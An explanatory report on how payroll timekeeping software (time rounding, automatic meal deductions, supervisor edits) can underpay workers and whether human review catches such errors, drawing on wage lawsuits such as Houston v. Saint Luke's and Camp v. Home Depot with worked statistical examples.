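# Does human review catch automated errors that favor the operator? Evidence from timekeeping lawsuits and other cases

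## How payroll software changes recorded hours, and who is supposed to check it

Many organizations use automated systems to work out what they owe people. An employer's payroll software counts the hours that go on a paycheck, a state agency's program flags benefit claims as fraud, and an insurer's program picks out medical claims to deny. The operator is the party that deploys such a system and gains or loses by its mistakes. An operator-favoring error is a mistake by the system that leaves the operator better off and someone else worse off. The people who check the results often work for the operator, so they have little reason to look for these errors, and it takes evidence to establish whether they find them anyway.

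American payroll offers a lot of evidence because many people depend on the software and workers have sued over it hundreds of times. *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance* (Tippett, Alexander and Eigen, 2017) cites a government figure that 58.5 percent of US workers were paid hourly in 2015. It also describes how a timecard is usually processed: the worker clocks in and out, the software applies the employer's rules, a supervisor edits and approves the card, and payroll pays the worker.

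### One shift, from clock to paycheck

In a hypothetical example, a nurse is scheduled from 7:00 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., with an unpaid half hour for lunch. The nurse badges in at 6:53 and starts reading charts, eats at the desk while answering patients' calls, and badges out at 3:37.

The clock stores the exact times, 6:53 and 3:37, which span 8 hours and 44 minutes. These times are the raw record, meaning the data before the system alters it.

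Next is time rounding, which moves each clock time to a nearby mark and bases pay on that time instead of the recorded minute. With quarter-hour rounding, 6:53 becomes 7:00 (6:52 would have become 6:45) and 3:37 becomes 3:30, so the nurse loses fourteen minutes of paid time. The employer can compare the recorded and rounded times, while the nurse may not know that rounding happens and may have no access to the exact punches. Whoever controls the settings can switch the rule off, and a supervisor with editing rights could type the minutes back in. If nobody does, the employer gains on this shift. Had the nurse arrived at 7:07 and left at 3:23, the employer would have paid for fourteen extra minutes under the same rule.

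Next the software applies an automatic meal deduction, a rule that subtracts a meal break, usually 30 minutes, whether or not the worker took it, leaving exactly 8 hours on the timecard. The clock data doesn't show that the nurse worked through lunch, because the nurse never punched out for it. Tippett and colleagues warn that the deduction may not be visible on the worker's electronic timecard either.

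To get the half hour back, the nurse has to file an exception report, the form or log entry a person must submit to undo an automatic result. If the nurse forgets, or the supervisor never enters the report into the system, the deduction stands and the employer keeps the half hour. (A colleague who lingers over lunch for fifty minutes and loses pay for only thirty comes out ahead, so the deduction can err the other way too.)

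Some employers also ask workers to attest that their time cards are right. Kronos, one of the largest vendors, sold an add-on that let employees approve or reject their managers' changes, though Tippett and colleagues quote a blogger who called it "little-known." Attestation can catch an error only if the worker notices it. If a nurse is scheduled for eight paid hours and works a few minutes more, a card showing eight hours still looks correct. If the nurse confirms it, the extra minutes go unpaid and the employer has a signed statement that the card is right.

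The supervisor is the last person to check the card before payroll and has the most power over it. In the standard Kronos process, the supervisor "edits and approves" the card, which then goes straight to payroll. To save time, the software may flag entries such as missed punches, early arrivals, late departures and overtime. Our nurse's total shows no overtime, so an overtime flag would not catch it. A supervisor who answers for the labor budget has a reason to question extra hours but little reason to look for missing ones. If that supervisor clicks through forty cards in ten minutes and sees only the totals, the result is nominal review, a human check that formally exists but whose reviewer lacks the time, information, authority or motive to change results.

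If the software removes 44 minutes from a shift and records eight hours, payroll pays the worker for eight hours. A clerk who receives only the approved total cannot see the missing time, so restoring it at that point takes a complaint, an audit or a lawsuit.

The invented shift is realistic. Elizabeth Tippett, a law professor at the University of Oregon, wrote in The Conversation (2018) about Jara Neal Willis, a Texas hospital nurse who usually clocked in a few minutes early, stayed late when patients needed help and often had lunch cut short. Tippett estimated that rounding and meal deductions could remove up to 44 minutes a day, or $1,382 a year at the federal minimum wage. The annual figure assumes 260 shifts at straight-time pay. If the nurse already has forty paid hours each week, the missing minutes are overtime and the loss rises to about $2,070.

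### What federal law asks of the employer

The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), the US federal law on minimum wages and overtime, defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work." *Part 785—Hours Worked* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires an employer to count work it never requested if the employer "knows or has reason to believe" that the work is going on. Management has to enforce any rule against unauthorized work, not just issue it, and "cannot sit back and accept the benefits without compensating for them."

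The phrase "has reason to believe" covers constructive knowledge, meaning facts the law treats an employer as knowing because reasonable diligence would have revealed them. A hospital whose charts show a nurse treating patients at noon every day may have constructive knowledge of missed lunches even if it never receives an exception report. How far an employer must search its own records is open to argument.

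Under federal regulations, a meal break can be unpaid only if the employee is completely relieved from duty, ordinarily for 30 minutes or more. An office worker who has to eat at the desk is working. The federal rules don't mention automatic deductions, but courts have generally tolerated them where workers have a way to report a missed meal. How well that reporting process must work is at issue in cases such as Baptist Memorial and Levering.

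The federal rounding rule, 29 C.F.R. § 785.48(b) (*Use of time clocks*), dates from 1961, when clerks added up timecards by hand. It describes a long-standing practice of rounding start and stop times to the nearest five minutes, tenth of an hour or quarter hour, and states that this "presumably" averages out. The Labor Department accepts the practice for enforcement purposes if it does not result, "over a period of time, in failure to compensate" workers for the time they actually worked.

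That condition can be read in at least three ways, because neutrality, the property that a system's errors average out over time, can be measured at different levels. Rounding could be neutral on every shift, though almost no rounding is. It could be neutral for each worker over a year. Or it could be neutral only for the workforce as a whole, in which case a nurse who always comes early loses paid time every week and a colleague who always comes a little late gains it. The regulation refers to "the employees" and does not say how long the "period of time" is. Workers and employers have disputed standards of this kind in cases involving Saint Luke's, Home Depot and Providence.

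Employers can also cite the paragraph just before the rounding rule. It allows employers to disregard early punches and not pay for the time before a shift when workers arrive early voluntarily and do no work. A punch at 6:53 doesn't prove that work began then. If the nurse had spent the next seven minutes having coffee in the break room, paying from 7:00 would have been correct. The Texas Workforce Commission, a state agency, advises employers not to let people clock in or out more than a minute or two early or late.

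Federal law also doesn't cover all unpaid work time. The FLSA guarantees the minimum wage and overtime, so a well-paid nurse who loses 44 minutes in a thirty-hour week may have no federal claim, because the week's pay still averages far above the minimum wage. State law often covers this unpaid time.

### Thirteen products in 2017

Tippett and colleagues studied the software through vendors' websites, manuals and YouTube training videos. They did not install it, because licenses were expensive and the terms of service seemed to bar research. They chose products mainly by whether training videos existed, so the sample, which included Kronos, ADP, Intuit and some start-ups, was not random. A video can prove that a feature exists, but it often leaves unclear whether the vendor or the customer chose the setting on the screen. Tippett acknowledged in an earlier article for The Conversation that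 the team had not measured misuse. The findings are now nearly a decade old and describe what the products could do then.

Some employers rounded clock times to set pay but used the exact times to judge punctuality. Vanderbilt University's instructions told staff that a punch up to seven minutes late would round back to the scheduled start, but that they might still be marked tardy. The University of Miami told supervisors to base discipline on actual clock times. Workers under such a policy have good reason to arrive a few minutes early and leave a few minutes late, and rounding removes those minutes from their pay. Tippett and colleagues compare the effect to house odds in a casino. Vanderbilt's manual included four worked examples of rounding, which were for teaching and not drawn from payroll data. All four reduced the worker's time, by a total of 43 minutes.

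The study also suggests that no employer is likely to adopt a rounding policy that overpays its workers. This guess about motive is a weaker part of the argument. Companies defend rounding as a way to make payroll predictable, and some may have kept an old setting without ever calculating its effect on pay.

Several products let employers automatically deduct breaks for whole groups of workers, and one could add a break when the raw record showed none. This can correct the record when someone takes lunch but forgets to punch out. But vendors were also selling clocks precise enough to catch employees who padded their hours, and Tippett and colleagues ask why the same clocks could not record lunch.

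They criticized supervisor editing most heavily. In the mainstream products, a supervisor could change a time card and send it to payroll without returning it to the worker. One training video showed a pop-up with options to approve "all," "some" or "none" of an employee's overtime, although the law requires employers to pay for all overtime already worked. Another product let supervisors "carry forward" hours into a later pay period. The obvious use is to avoid paying overtime, though the narrator described it as a way to pay double time.

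In products for defense contractors, by contrast, a supervisor could accept or reject a time card, but only the employee could change it. One vendor, BigTime, charged an extra $5 per user per month for its defense version. The technology in these products was no more advanced, but Defense Department auditors check how contractors keep time, and their manual advises that supervisors responsible for contract budgets should not be able to change employees' time records. The Labor Department's recordkeeping rules, last revised in 1987, did not require a log of changes or a reason for each one.

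Audit trails often kept the original punches even when the screen made it look as if an edit had replaced them. These records could be hard to interpret, because exported data sometimes arrived as columns of numeric codes with no key, and many edits had no stated reason. An outside expert might see that a supervisor had cut twenty minutes but be unable to tell whether the edit was a correction or wage theft.

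Robin Shea, who advises employers and has 30 years of experience in employment litigation, replied in Constangy's *Is your timekeeping system creating wage-hour liability?* that the study was too quick to assume that managers want to cheat. Shea avoids the term "wage theft" because underpayment can also come from ignorance of the law, from mistakes, or from workers who underreport their own hours. Supervisors also have honest reasons to edit entries, as when someone types 80 hours for 8.0. But Shea agreed that the software should keep the original entry, require an explanation for any edit and tell the employee about it. The case for these three safeguards is fairly strong, since both a critic of the products and a lawyer who advises employers support them.

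*Wage Against the Machine* (Kelley, 2023) examines newer programs that infer working time from keystrokes and webcams. These programs miss work such as a phone call taken on a walk or an hour spent with a printed document. Many let workers add this time by hand, which practitioners described as frustrating and easy to forget. As with exception reports, workers have to correct the record themselves, but for more of the day. Kelley, a former Labor Department adviser, also expects rounding to become harder to defend now that clocks can record time in milliseconds.

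According to the National Law Review, some systems go further and use AI to predict when a worker took a break, based on past entries and shift schedules, and then fill in the times. The US Department of Labor addressed these systems in a 2024 bulletin to its field staff, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace*. As the law firm Ogletree Deakins summarized it, human oversight is necessary to keep such tools within the law. National Law Review's *Understanding the DOL's Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2024-1* adds that employers cannot escape liability by blaming software that predicts or deducts breaks. The bulletin makes employers responsible, but their staff may still not notice when the software records a lunch break that a worker didn't take.

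### A slanted rule or a slanted review

The errors left on a set of paychecks may mostly favor the employer because the payroll rule itself does, as when rounding is combined with a strict attendance policy. Or the rule may err equally in both directions, and the slant may come from asymmetric correction, in which reviewers fix errors that hurt the operator (here, the employer) more often than errors that help it.

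A hypothetical example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose a system makes 200 errors of equal size. Half hurt the operator, and reviewers catch 80 percent of these. The other half help the operator, and reviewers catch 20 percent of them.

| | Errors that hurt the operator | Errors that help the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 100 |
| Caught and fixed | 80 | 20 |
| Left after review | 20 | 80 |

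Of the 100 errors that remain after review, 80 favor the operator. Review has cut the number of errors in half, which a manager could truthfully report as a success. But if each error is ten minutes, review has also turned a system with no net effect on pay into one that underpays workers by 600 minutes. If the rule had initially made 80 errors in the operator's favor and 20 in the workers' favor, the same reviewers would leave 64 and 4, so 94 percent of the remaining errors would favor the operator.

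This example doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, only a screen that flags overtime but not a missed lunch. Workers can counteract this bias because they tend to complain about being underpaid but not about being overpaid. Kronos's marketing, which Tippett and colleagues quote, cited an estimate that nearly 12 percent of hourly workers regularly overstate their time by two hours per pay period. How much workers' checking offsets the supervisor's depends on what they can see, and they may see very little when times are rounded and deductions are hidden.

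You can't tell from the final paychecks alone which source is to blame. You also need the raw record, the system's output before anyone edited it, and a log of edits with reasons. Even then, averages across the log can mislead. Tippett and colleagues imagine an employer whose thousands of edits add ten minutes each on average, which seems to favor workers. Sorting those edits by reason might show that supervisors added time for forgotten punches, where they had little choice, and cut it wherever they had discretion.

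### The trouble with learning from lawsuits

Most of the detailed evidence on payroll software comes from lawsuits, which overrepresent systems that went wrong. Workers rarely sue over rounding that came out even or in their favor, and lawyers rarely take a case unless the loss is large enough to pay for it. We therefore can't use the number of complaints about meal deductions to estimate the share of employers whose deductions are accurate.

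Many real losses never reach a court. Progressive Policy Institute's *Ensuring Working Americans Get Paid What They Deserve* (2024) points out that many workers don't know their rights well enough to recognize lost wages. Others have to take their disputes to individual arbitration, as Nonprofit Quarterly noted after a 2018 Supreme Court ruling. So court records make bad systems look more typical than they are but also omit some of them, and there is no obvious way to estimate the net effect.

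For *How Employers Profit from Digital Wage Theft Under the FLSA*, Tippett (2018) read 330 cases on rounding, meal deductions and supervisors who shaved hours. The cases convinced Tippett that workers had lost money, but not that anyone could estimate how often. In one case, brought by casino workers, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that 2,100 employees had lost 87,710 hours to rounding over five years, worth about $950,000. That is about eight hours a year per person, or roughly two minutes a shift, which few people would notice on a paycheck. The policy covered 28,000 workers, and Tippett estimated that the company saved $12.6 million if all of them lost time at the same rate. That assumption is doubtful, since those who joined the suit may have lost more than those who stayed out. The case settled for $450,000, so no court ruled on the expert's figures.

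Litigation provides detail about how the checking worked, through testimony, policies, and sometimes the raw punches for every shift. It can show that supervisors approved time cards for years without noticing a loss, but not how common such supervisors are.

The parties also disagree about what counts as an error. An employer can argue that the software rounded as it was set to, that federal regulators have accepted the practice since 1961, and that fourteen minutes lost on one shift are not an error if other shifts make up for them. Workers compare their pay with the time they worked, so they count the lost minutes as an error even if they gain time on later shifts. Both sides can cite the same raw record, and the answer may depend on whether one totals the gains and losses by shift, by worker or across the whole payroll.

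## Saint Luke's: how an even-handed rounding rule came to favor the hospital

Torri Houston, a former hourly employee of Saint Luke's Health System, a hospital group in Missouri, sued it in 2017 on behalf of herself and her coworkers, claiming that rounding had cost them pay. The two sides used the same raw record but disagreed about how to add it up. Judge Gruender (2023), writing for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, described the hospital's rule in *Houston v. Saint Luke's Health System, Inc*.

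The software stored the exact minute of every punch. If someone clocked in or out within six minutes of the scheduled time, the hospital paid as though the punch had come at the scheduled time. A worker who clocked in at 8:56 for a 9:00 shift wasn't paid for those four minutes, while one who clocked out at 4:54 from a shift ending at 5:00 was paid until 5:00.

Both sides agreed that the rule was neutral on its face, since it works the same way in both directions. But the workers' expert estimated that it gave the hospital about 74,000 hours of unpaid time over roughly six and a half years.

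### How attendance habits tilt the rule

Let A be the number of minutes a worker clocks in before the scheduled start, and B the number of minutes the worker clocks out after the scheduled end. Arriving late makes A negative, and leaving early makes B negative. Lunch aside, the worker is on the clock for the scheduled shift plus A + B. If both punches fall inside the six-minute window, the hospital pays for the scheduled shift only, so:

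unpaid time = (scheduled shift + A + B) − scheduled shift = A + B

A worker who arrives four minutes early and leaves three minutes late loses seven minutes of pay, while one who arrives four minutes late and leaves three minutes early gains seven.

Over many shifts, the average loss per shift is the average of A plus the average of B. This holds even if the two are linked, as when people who arrive late stay late to make up for it. The sum is zero only if the early and late times cancel, and nothing in the rule ensures that they do. Four minutes early and four minutes late count equally, but workers may be early far more often than late. The federal rounding rule's statement that rounding "presumably" averages out therefore rests on a guess about when people come and go.

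Employers influence when people clock in and out. Penalties for lateness, like those in the attendance policies at Vanderbilt and the University of Miami, discourage the late arrivals that would offset early ones under rounding. Nextgov's *Digital Time-Tracking Systems Are Draining Worker Pay* (2018) reports that the Texas hospital where Jara Neal Willis worked could discipline people for arriving even a minute late. Its managers also shamed workers who clocked out late, calling it "mooching." Under quarter-hour rounding, staying eight minutes late can earn a paid quarter hour, so the managers were also discouraging late departures that would have helped workers.

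A nurse can't leave at the end of a shift until a colleague has taken over, and the handover may run long if a patient needs something. As a result, nurses often leave late and rarely leave early.

In an invented example, a worker under no particular pressure is equally likely to arrive four minutes early, two minutes early, two minutes late or four minutes late, and leaves on the same pattern, so the early and late minutes cancel out. Then a manager starts writing up anyone who clocks in late, and the worker arrives exactly on time on the days when they would have been late. A is now 4, 2, 0 or 0, which averages 1.5 minutes. If patient handovers also rule out leaving early, B averages 1.5 minutes as well.

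| Illustration | Average A | Average B | Unpaid per shift | Unpaid per year (240 shifts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure on attendance | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min | 0 hours |
| Penalties for lateness | 1.5 min | 0 min | 1.5 min | 6 hours |
| Penalties for lateness, plus handovers | 1.5 min | 1.5 min | 3 min | 12 hours |

The worker in this example did not start arriving any earlier. The worker loses time only because the late arrivals and early departures that had offset the unpaid minutes disappeared. Real workers would probably lose more, because someone who gets in trouble for being one minute late will tend to aim to arrive a few minutes early. And if nobody ever arrives late or leaves early, A + B can't be negative on any shift, so averaging over a longer period won't bring the average back to zero.

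It is less certain that this happened at Saint Luke's. Gruender didn't discuss how the hospital treated lateness or how long handovers took, and the workers' reasons for punching early or late were irrelevant to the appeal. Rounding added time to more than a third of shifts, so many people must have been arriving late or leaving early, and any pressure on attendance can't have been overwhelming. But even a slight tendency to punch in early or out late would be enough to make rounding favor the hospital if it lasted for years.

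### What the two experts found

Each side hired an expert to analyze how rounding affected pay. Scott Baggett, for the workers, studied more than 7 million shifts by 13,000 employees from April 2012 to September 2018. Deborah Foster, for the hospital, looked at the last two years, the last three years and the full period separately. They reached nearly the same results, and both sides agreed that the small differences didn't matter for the ruling, so the courts only had to decide how to interpret the results.

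| How one counts | What rounding did at Saint Luke's |
|---|---|
| By shift | Took time from roughly half of shifts, gave extra time on just over a third, left the rest unchanged |
| By worker | Cut time for nearly two thirds of workers, added time for about a third |
| Whole workforce | Cut about 74,000 hours in total |

Foster found that the workers who lost time lost an average of 6.5 hours over two years, 8.5 hours over three, and 11.5 hours over the full period. Those who gained time gained about half as much. Foster's figures fit Baggett's total well. If two thirds of workers lost 11.5 hours and one third gained half of that, the average worker lost a net of about 5.75 hours. Dividing Baggett's 74,000 hours among 13,000 workers gives 5.7.

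The employees who gained from rounding gained perhaps six hours each on average over the full period. That is a lot to attribute to luck when rounding changes each shift by a few minutes. They probably had different habits from their colleagues, or jobs that were easier to leave on time.

Baggett estimated about $140,000 in lost overtime for the two years that the federal claim covered, and about $2.2 million over the full period for a separate claim under Missouri law that the hospital had unjustly enriched itself. HR Dive, a trade news site, put the total for the two groups at more than $2 million. The federal amount is much smaller partly because it covers less time and partly because it counts only overtime.

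Houston lost time on nearly half of shifts and gained time on only a fifth. The total loss was 7.6 hours, worth $205.13, or about $32 a year, an amount few people would hire a lawyer to recover.

The 74,000 hours, spread over 7 million shifts, come to only about 38 seconds a shift, much less than the ordinary daily variation of a few minutes either way. But workers in Baggett's data averaged about 540 shifts each, enough for the ordinary variation to mostly cancel out while the 38 seconds added up. Baggett found that the workers' net loss grew steadily over time, which is what a lasting bias in the hospital's favor would produce.

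Gruender put the hospital's benefit at one free hour of labor per employee per year. That figure appears to come from dividing each worker's loss by the whole six and a half years, although many people can't have worked there that long. At 38 seconds a shift, someone working 240 shifts a year would lose about two and a half hours, which is still a small loss for one person but more than twice the court's figure.

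### Three reasons for calling the rule neutral

In March 2022 the federal district court in Kansas City granted the hospital summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because it saw no dispute over facts that could change the outcome. It gave three reasons for finding the rule neutral in practice. In August 2023 the appeals court threw out that judgment and sent the case back.

The district court thought that workers lost little time per shift. Gruender observed that the loss on a shift had to be small, because the rule operates only within a six-minute window. With one window at each end of the shift, a worker can lose at most twelve minutes a day. An employer could take all twelve minutes from every worker on every shift, which adds up to 48 hours per worker over 240 shifts a year, and each day's loss would still look minor. Under the federal regulation, the test is whether rounding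 leaves workers underpaid over a period of time.

The district court also reasoned that because rounding both added and subtracted time, a different period might have produced a different result. The appeals court agreed that workers will lose time in some periods and gain it in others, and that one "cherry-picked" period probably proves little. It compared two earlier cases to distinguish bad luck from a pattern.

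In *Corbin v. Time Warner* (2016), an employee gained from rounding in some pay periods and lost in others, for a net difference of $15 over a year. A few more pay periods could have reversed that difference, and the employee lost the case for that reason. In *Aguilar v. Management & Training Corp.* (2020), 122 correctional officers were on the clock longer than scheduled for nearly every shift. They lost $350,000 to rounding over four years, about $717 per officer per year, and an appeals court let their claim go ahead.

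Saint Luke's workers lost far less money than the officers did, but their losses were also regular. They came out behind over two years, three years and the full period. The hospital could have rebutted this with a meaningful stretch of time in which workers broke even or gained, but it didn't offer one, even though it had years of data to search.

The district court's remaining reason was that rounding took time from about half of shifts and added time to the rest or left them unchanged. Foster's consulting firm, Edgeworth Economics, announced the ruling as a win for its client in *Summary Judgement Granted in Favor of Edgeworth Client*. According to the firm, the judge called the policy "neutral as applied" and cited Foster's calculation that rounding had taken time from 49.2 percent of shifts.

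This test wrongly groups the unchanged shifts with those that gained time. A rule that took four minutes from 49 percent of shifts and never added a minute to any would also pass. The fair comparison is between the half of shifts that lost time and the third or so that gained it, and even that leaves out how many minutes were lost and gained.

Another invented example uses proportions close to those at Saint Luke's. Over a worker's 20 shifts, rounding takes four minutes from each of 10 shifts, adds three minutes to each of 7 and leaves 3 unchanged. The worker loses 40 minutes and gains 21, a net loss of 19 minutes. At that rate, the loss over a year of 240 shifts is 3.8 hours. Someone who only counted shifts would think the rounding was balanced, because 10 shifts lost time and 10 didn't.

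The appeals court looked instead at how individual employees fared and how they fared as a group. "No matter how one slices the data," Gruender wrote, most employees did worse than they would have on exact times, and so did the employees as a group. The court therefore didn't have to decide which measure the law requires. Saint Luke's had argued that a rounding policy can be neutral even if some workers lose by it, and Houston's side didn't dispute that. The choice between the measures can decide a case when gains and losses roughly balance across the payroll, as in the dispute over See's Candy.

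The district judge's ruling bears on whether people catch errors that favor the operator, because the judge didn't work for the hospital and had the complete figures from both experts. Those figures included the finding, also supplied by the hospital's own expert, that nearly two thirds of workers lost time. The review was substantive, but the judge relied on a measure that could not show the problem.

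A supervisor approving time cards would have had even less chance of noticing the loss, because each rounded card looks correct on its own. To find it, someone had to subtract the paid time from the exact time across thousands of shifts. The hospital had both sets of times, but Gruender doesn't mention anyone making this comparison before the lawsuit.

### The hospital's case for rounding

The hospital had a serious argument that not all the missing minutes were work. Employees might clock in and then walk down the hall for coffee, or pack up and say goodbye to coworkers before clocking out. Saint Luke's pointed to the "practical realities of time clock placement" in a large building. The average loss was 38 seconds a shift. If the walk from the clock to the ward didn't count as work, a one-minute walk would more than offset that loss, and paying by the exact punch could have overpaid people.

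But Saint Luke's had given up this argument for the purposes of its motion. It agreed that all time on the clock was work so that it could ask for a ruling on the rounding policy alone, and the appeals court held it to that agreement. In a footnote, Gruender called the posture of the case "odd" and wrote that the parties had subjected the rounding rule to "artificial examination unmoored from practical realities." A lawyer summarizing the case for SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reported that the court had called the hospital's concession unwise, but Gruender's criticism was milder and directed at both parties.

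The coffee argument might show that the hospital didn't underpay its staff overall, but it wouldn't make rounding an accurate way to measure work. A nurse who starts reading charts at 8:56 loses four minutes of pay, while a colleague who arrives at 9:04 and then gets coffee is paid from 9:00.

Saint Luke's could also have invoked the *de minimis* doctrine in federal wage law, which lets employers disregard trifling amounts of time. The district court hadn't decided whether the doctrine applied to the wage claims, and the appeals court declined to be the first to decide. So the 38 seconds might not have counted legally, even if all of them were work.

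The hospital also objected that no employer would ever round if it had to keep auditing its policy over different periods, and that a ruling for the workers would in effect nullify a regulation that employers had relied on for decades. Gruender replied that the regulation doesn't require rounding and permits it only on a condition. "This is not like the old days of punch cards and hand arithmetic," he wrote, and checking the condition is easy when software already records the exact times.

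Gruender's reply is convincing about the burden of checking, but it also supports part of the hospital's point, because an employer that has to test its rounding against the exact times could avoid that work by paying from the exact times instead. Some lawyers were recommending audits anyway, including one who told HR Dive the year before the ruling that employers who round need periodic checks to make sure the practice doesn't favor them.

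### Reactions and the settlement

The Secretary of Labor, whose department enforces the federal rounding rule, filed as a friend of the court supporting Houston against the employer that relied on the rule. Gruender lists the Secretary's support in his opinion but does not discuss the department's arguments.

The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, published a more skeptical commentary, *Rounding Error*, which gives its author's views and not the group's. The commentary overstates the decision by presenting it as having invalidated a longstanding regulation. The regulation survived, and the court held only that the workers had enough evidence to dispute whether this policy met its terms.

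The commentary also states that rounding benefited the employer "two-thirds of the time." Two thirds is the share of workers who lost time; the share of shifts was about half. This slip makes the rule look more lopsided from day to day than it was, whereas the district court's made it look even.

The author suspected that human nature kept the errors from evening out, since people don't come and go at random. Workers could have timed their punches to benefit from the rounding, but if they had done so successfully, the totals would have favored them. Despite the doubts about the ruling, the author ends the commentary by advising employers to pay for every minute worked, because automation has made rounding both obsolete and legally risky.

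The case never reached a trial on whether the early and late minutes were work. Freedman (2024), in *Health System's $1.75M Wage Deal Gets Final OK*, reported that a federal judge had approved a $1.75 million settlement covering nearly 27,000 employees, or about $65 each before any legal fees. The settlement covered about twice as many people as the 13,000 in Baggett's analysis, so one can't directly compare it with Baggett's $2.2 million estimate. A settlement also reflects the cost and risk of continuing a lawsuit, and doesn't establish that the hospital owed the money.

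Yale New Haven Health, a Connecticut hospital network, settled a similar suit by workers who alleged that it had systematically modified and rounded their time sheets, according to Law360's *Yale Health Network Settles Workers' Time Rounding Suit*.

Saint Luke's faced a later suit over unpaid meal breaks, which has gone worse for the workers so far. According to Law360's *Kaiser v. Saint Luke's Health System, Inc* (2024), a federal judge refused in December 2025 to let nurses and technicians proceed as a group, finding that they hadn't offered enough evidence about interrupted breaks. Houston's side had exact punches from millions of shifts, but a nurse who gets called away from lunch may not record a punch.

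## Home Depot and See's Candy: the case that rounding errors even out

Workers at Saint Luke's lost about 74,000 hours to rounding, but the same comparison of exact and rounded times favored workers at two large employers in California. Those results are the best evidence for the employers' position that rounding errors even out over time.

The candy chain See's Candy rounded each punch to the nearest tenth of an hour, so 7:58 and 8:02 both became 8:00. Pamela Silva, an hourly employee, sued in 2009. The company hired an economist, Ali Saad, to compare the exact and rounded times of its retail staff. According to the California Court of Appeal's *See's Candy Shops, Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego Cnty* (2012), Saad found that rounding had given the staff 2,230 extra paid hours between October 2005 and March 2010, or about 7 seconds a shift, though Silva herself had lost 28 minutes.

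The court held that a California employer may round work time if its policy is neutral on its face and doesn't underpay employees over time. It left open for trial whether See's Candy had met that test. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2013) reported that the California Supreme Court then declined to review the decision, which was the first in the state to expressly allow rounding.

Home Depot's figures come from a much larger set of records. The company's software recorded every punch to the minute, added up the shift and rounded the total to the nearest quarter hour. Two employees, Delmer Camp and Adriana Correa, sued. For the company's motion to end the case, both sides accepted an analysis of a ten percent sample, which covered 13,387 workers and nearly 4.3 million shifts. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Camp v. Home Depot U.S.A., Inc.* (2022), rounding had given those workers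 339,331 more paid minutes than exact timekeeping would have.

| Employer | Workers as a group | Average per shift | Person who sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| See's Candy | Gained 2,230 hours | 7 seconds gained | Silva lost 28 minutes |
| Home Depot (sample) | Gained 5,656 hours | 5 seconds gained | Camp lost 7.8 hours |
| Saint Luke's | Lost about 74,000 hours | 38 seconds lost | Houston lost 7.6 hours |

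Camp and Houston lost almost the same amount of time, although one worked under a system that overpaid the workforce and the other under a system that underpaid it. No one could have determined from their individual losses which system was which.

See's Candy and Home Depot both had rounding policies that overpaid their workers, though they may not have known it at the time. Tippett and colleagues had suggested that employers were unlikely to adopt such a policy.

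### Why the errors can cancel

Saint Luke's rounded to the schedule, whereas Home Depot rounded the total length of each shift to the nearest quarter hour. At Home Depot, one to seven extra minutes went unpaid, while eight to fourteen were paid as a full quarter hour. Someone who came four minutes early and left three minutes late would lose seven minutes under either rule. With one more minute of work, that person would lose eight minutes at Saint Luke's but gain seven at Home Depot.

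If the length of a worker's shifts varies by a quarter hour or so from day to day, rounding should add time about as often as it removes it, even if a strict lateness rule brings everyone in early.

Home Depot's data fit this fairly well. Rounding took time from 43.4 percent of shifts, by 3.5 minutes on average. The company reported that workers got the same pay or more on the other 56.6 percent, which combines unchanged shifts with gains, as the first judge in the Saint Luke's case did. Calculating from the totals shows that rounding must have added time to roughly 44 percent of shifts, by 3.6 minutes on average, so the gains and losses were close to even.

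See's Candy is a less clear example because it also had a grace period. Employees could punch in up to ten minutes early or punch out up to ten minutes late, and the company didn't pay them for those extra minutes because it assumed they weren't working. If they were, a manager had to adjust the record by hand. Saad's surplus measures the effect of rounding to tenths of an hour, so it can't show whether managers made those adjustments.

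The fullest legal defense of averaging is in the Ninth Circuit's *Corbin v. Time Warner Entertainment-Advance/Newhouse Partnership* (2016). Andre Corbin worked at a San Diego call center where the company rounded every punch, including those at lunch, to the nearest quarter hour. He gained or broke even on 58 percent of 269 shifts but still lost about $15 overall, which the Saint Luke's court later used as its example of bad luck. Corbin argued that a rounding policy is unlawful if any employee loses money under it.

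Judge Jay Bybee rejected this partly because the federal regulation refers to "employees" and the time "they" work. He also thought the argument would make rounding pointless. To be sure nobody had lost, an employer would have to "un-round" every punch in every pay period, which is the work that rounding is supposed to save. Workers could also choose the dates that suited them, so someone who lost ten minutes in January and gained twelve in February could sue over January alone.

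Bybee was right that Corbin's test, by banning individual losses, would amount to a ban on rounding. Even under a perfectly fair rule, about half of all workers will be behind at any given moment. But not every judge had accepted that this settles the matter. In an unpublished 2014 decision, another Ninth Circuit panel had let two Time Warner Cable employees continue their claims because they had lost time, while rejecting the claims of two colleagues who hadn't. Bybee's panel said it disagreed with that decision to the extent that it conflicted with its own.

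California's courts went further in favoring employers. In *AHMC Healthcare* (2018), an appeals court upheld quarter-hour rounding even though just over half the workers at one of two locations had lost small sums. The court considered it sufficient that the employees "viewed as a whole" had gained pay.

### How unusual was Camp's loss?

Camp lost a net 470 minutes over 1,240 shifts between March 2015 and October 2020. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much a worker could lose by chance.

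Suppose the rule is fair, so that the error on each shift is equally likely to fall anywhere from 7.5 minutes against the worker to 7.5 minutes in the worker's favor. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the error, is the width of that range divided by the square root of 12:

15 ÷ √12 ≈ 4.33 minutes per shift

If the error on one shift has no bearing on the next, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of shifts:

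4.33 × √1,240 ≈ 152 minutes

Camp's loss was about 3.1 standard deviations (470 ÷ 152). Under a fair rule, roughly one worker in a thousand would lose at least that much.

The phrase "averaging out" is slightly misleading. As a worker completes more shifts, the average error per shift shrinks toward zero, but the total error does not. After 1,240 shifts under a fair rule, about a third of workers would be more than two and a half hours ahead or behind.

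Home Depot employs so many people that some one-in-a-thousand losses are to be expected. Among the 13,387 workers in the sample, chance alone should produce about 14 whose losses were as extreme as Camp's for the number of shifts they worked. In the full group, which is ten times as large, it should produce around 140. Most of them would have lost fewer minutes than Camp, because the average worker in the sample had only 320 shifts. Any of these people could truthfully testify to having lost hours of pay, but their losses would not be evidence of a biased system. Camp also chose to sue, rather than being picked at random from the workforce.

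Silva and Corbin need even less explaining. On the same assumptions, both of their losses are within one standard deviation of zero.

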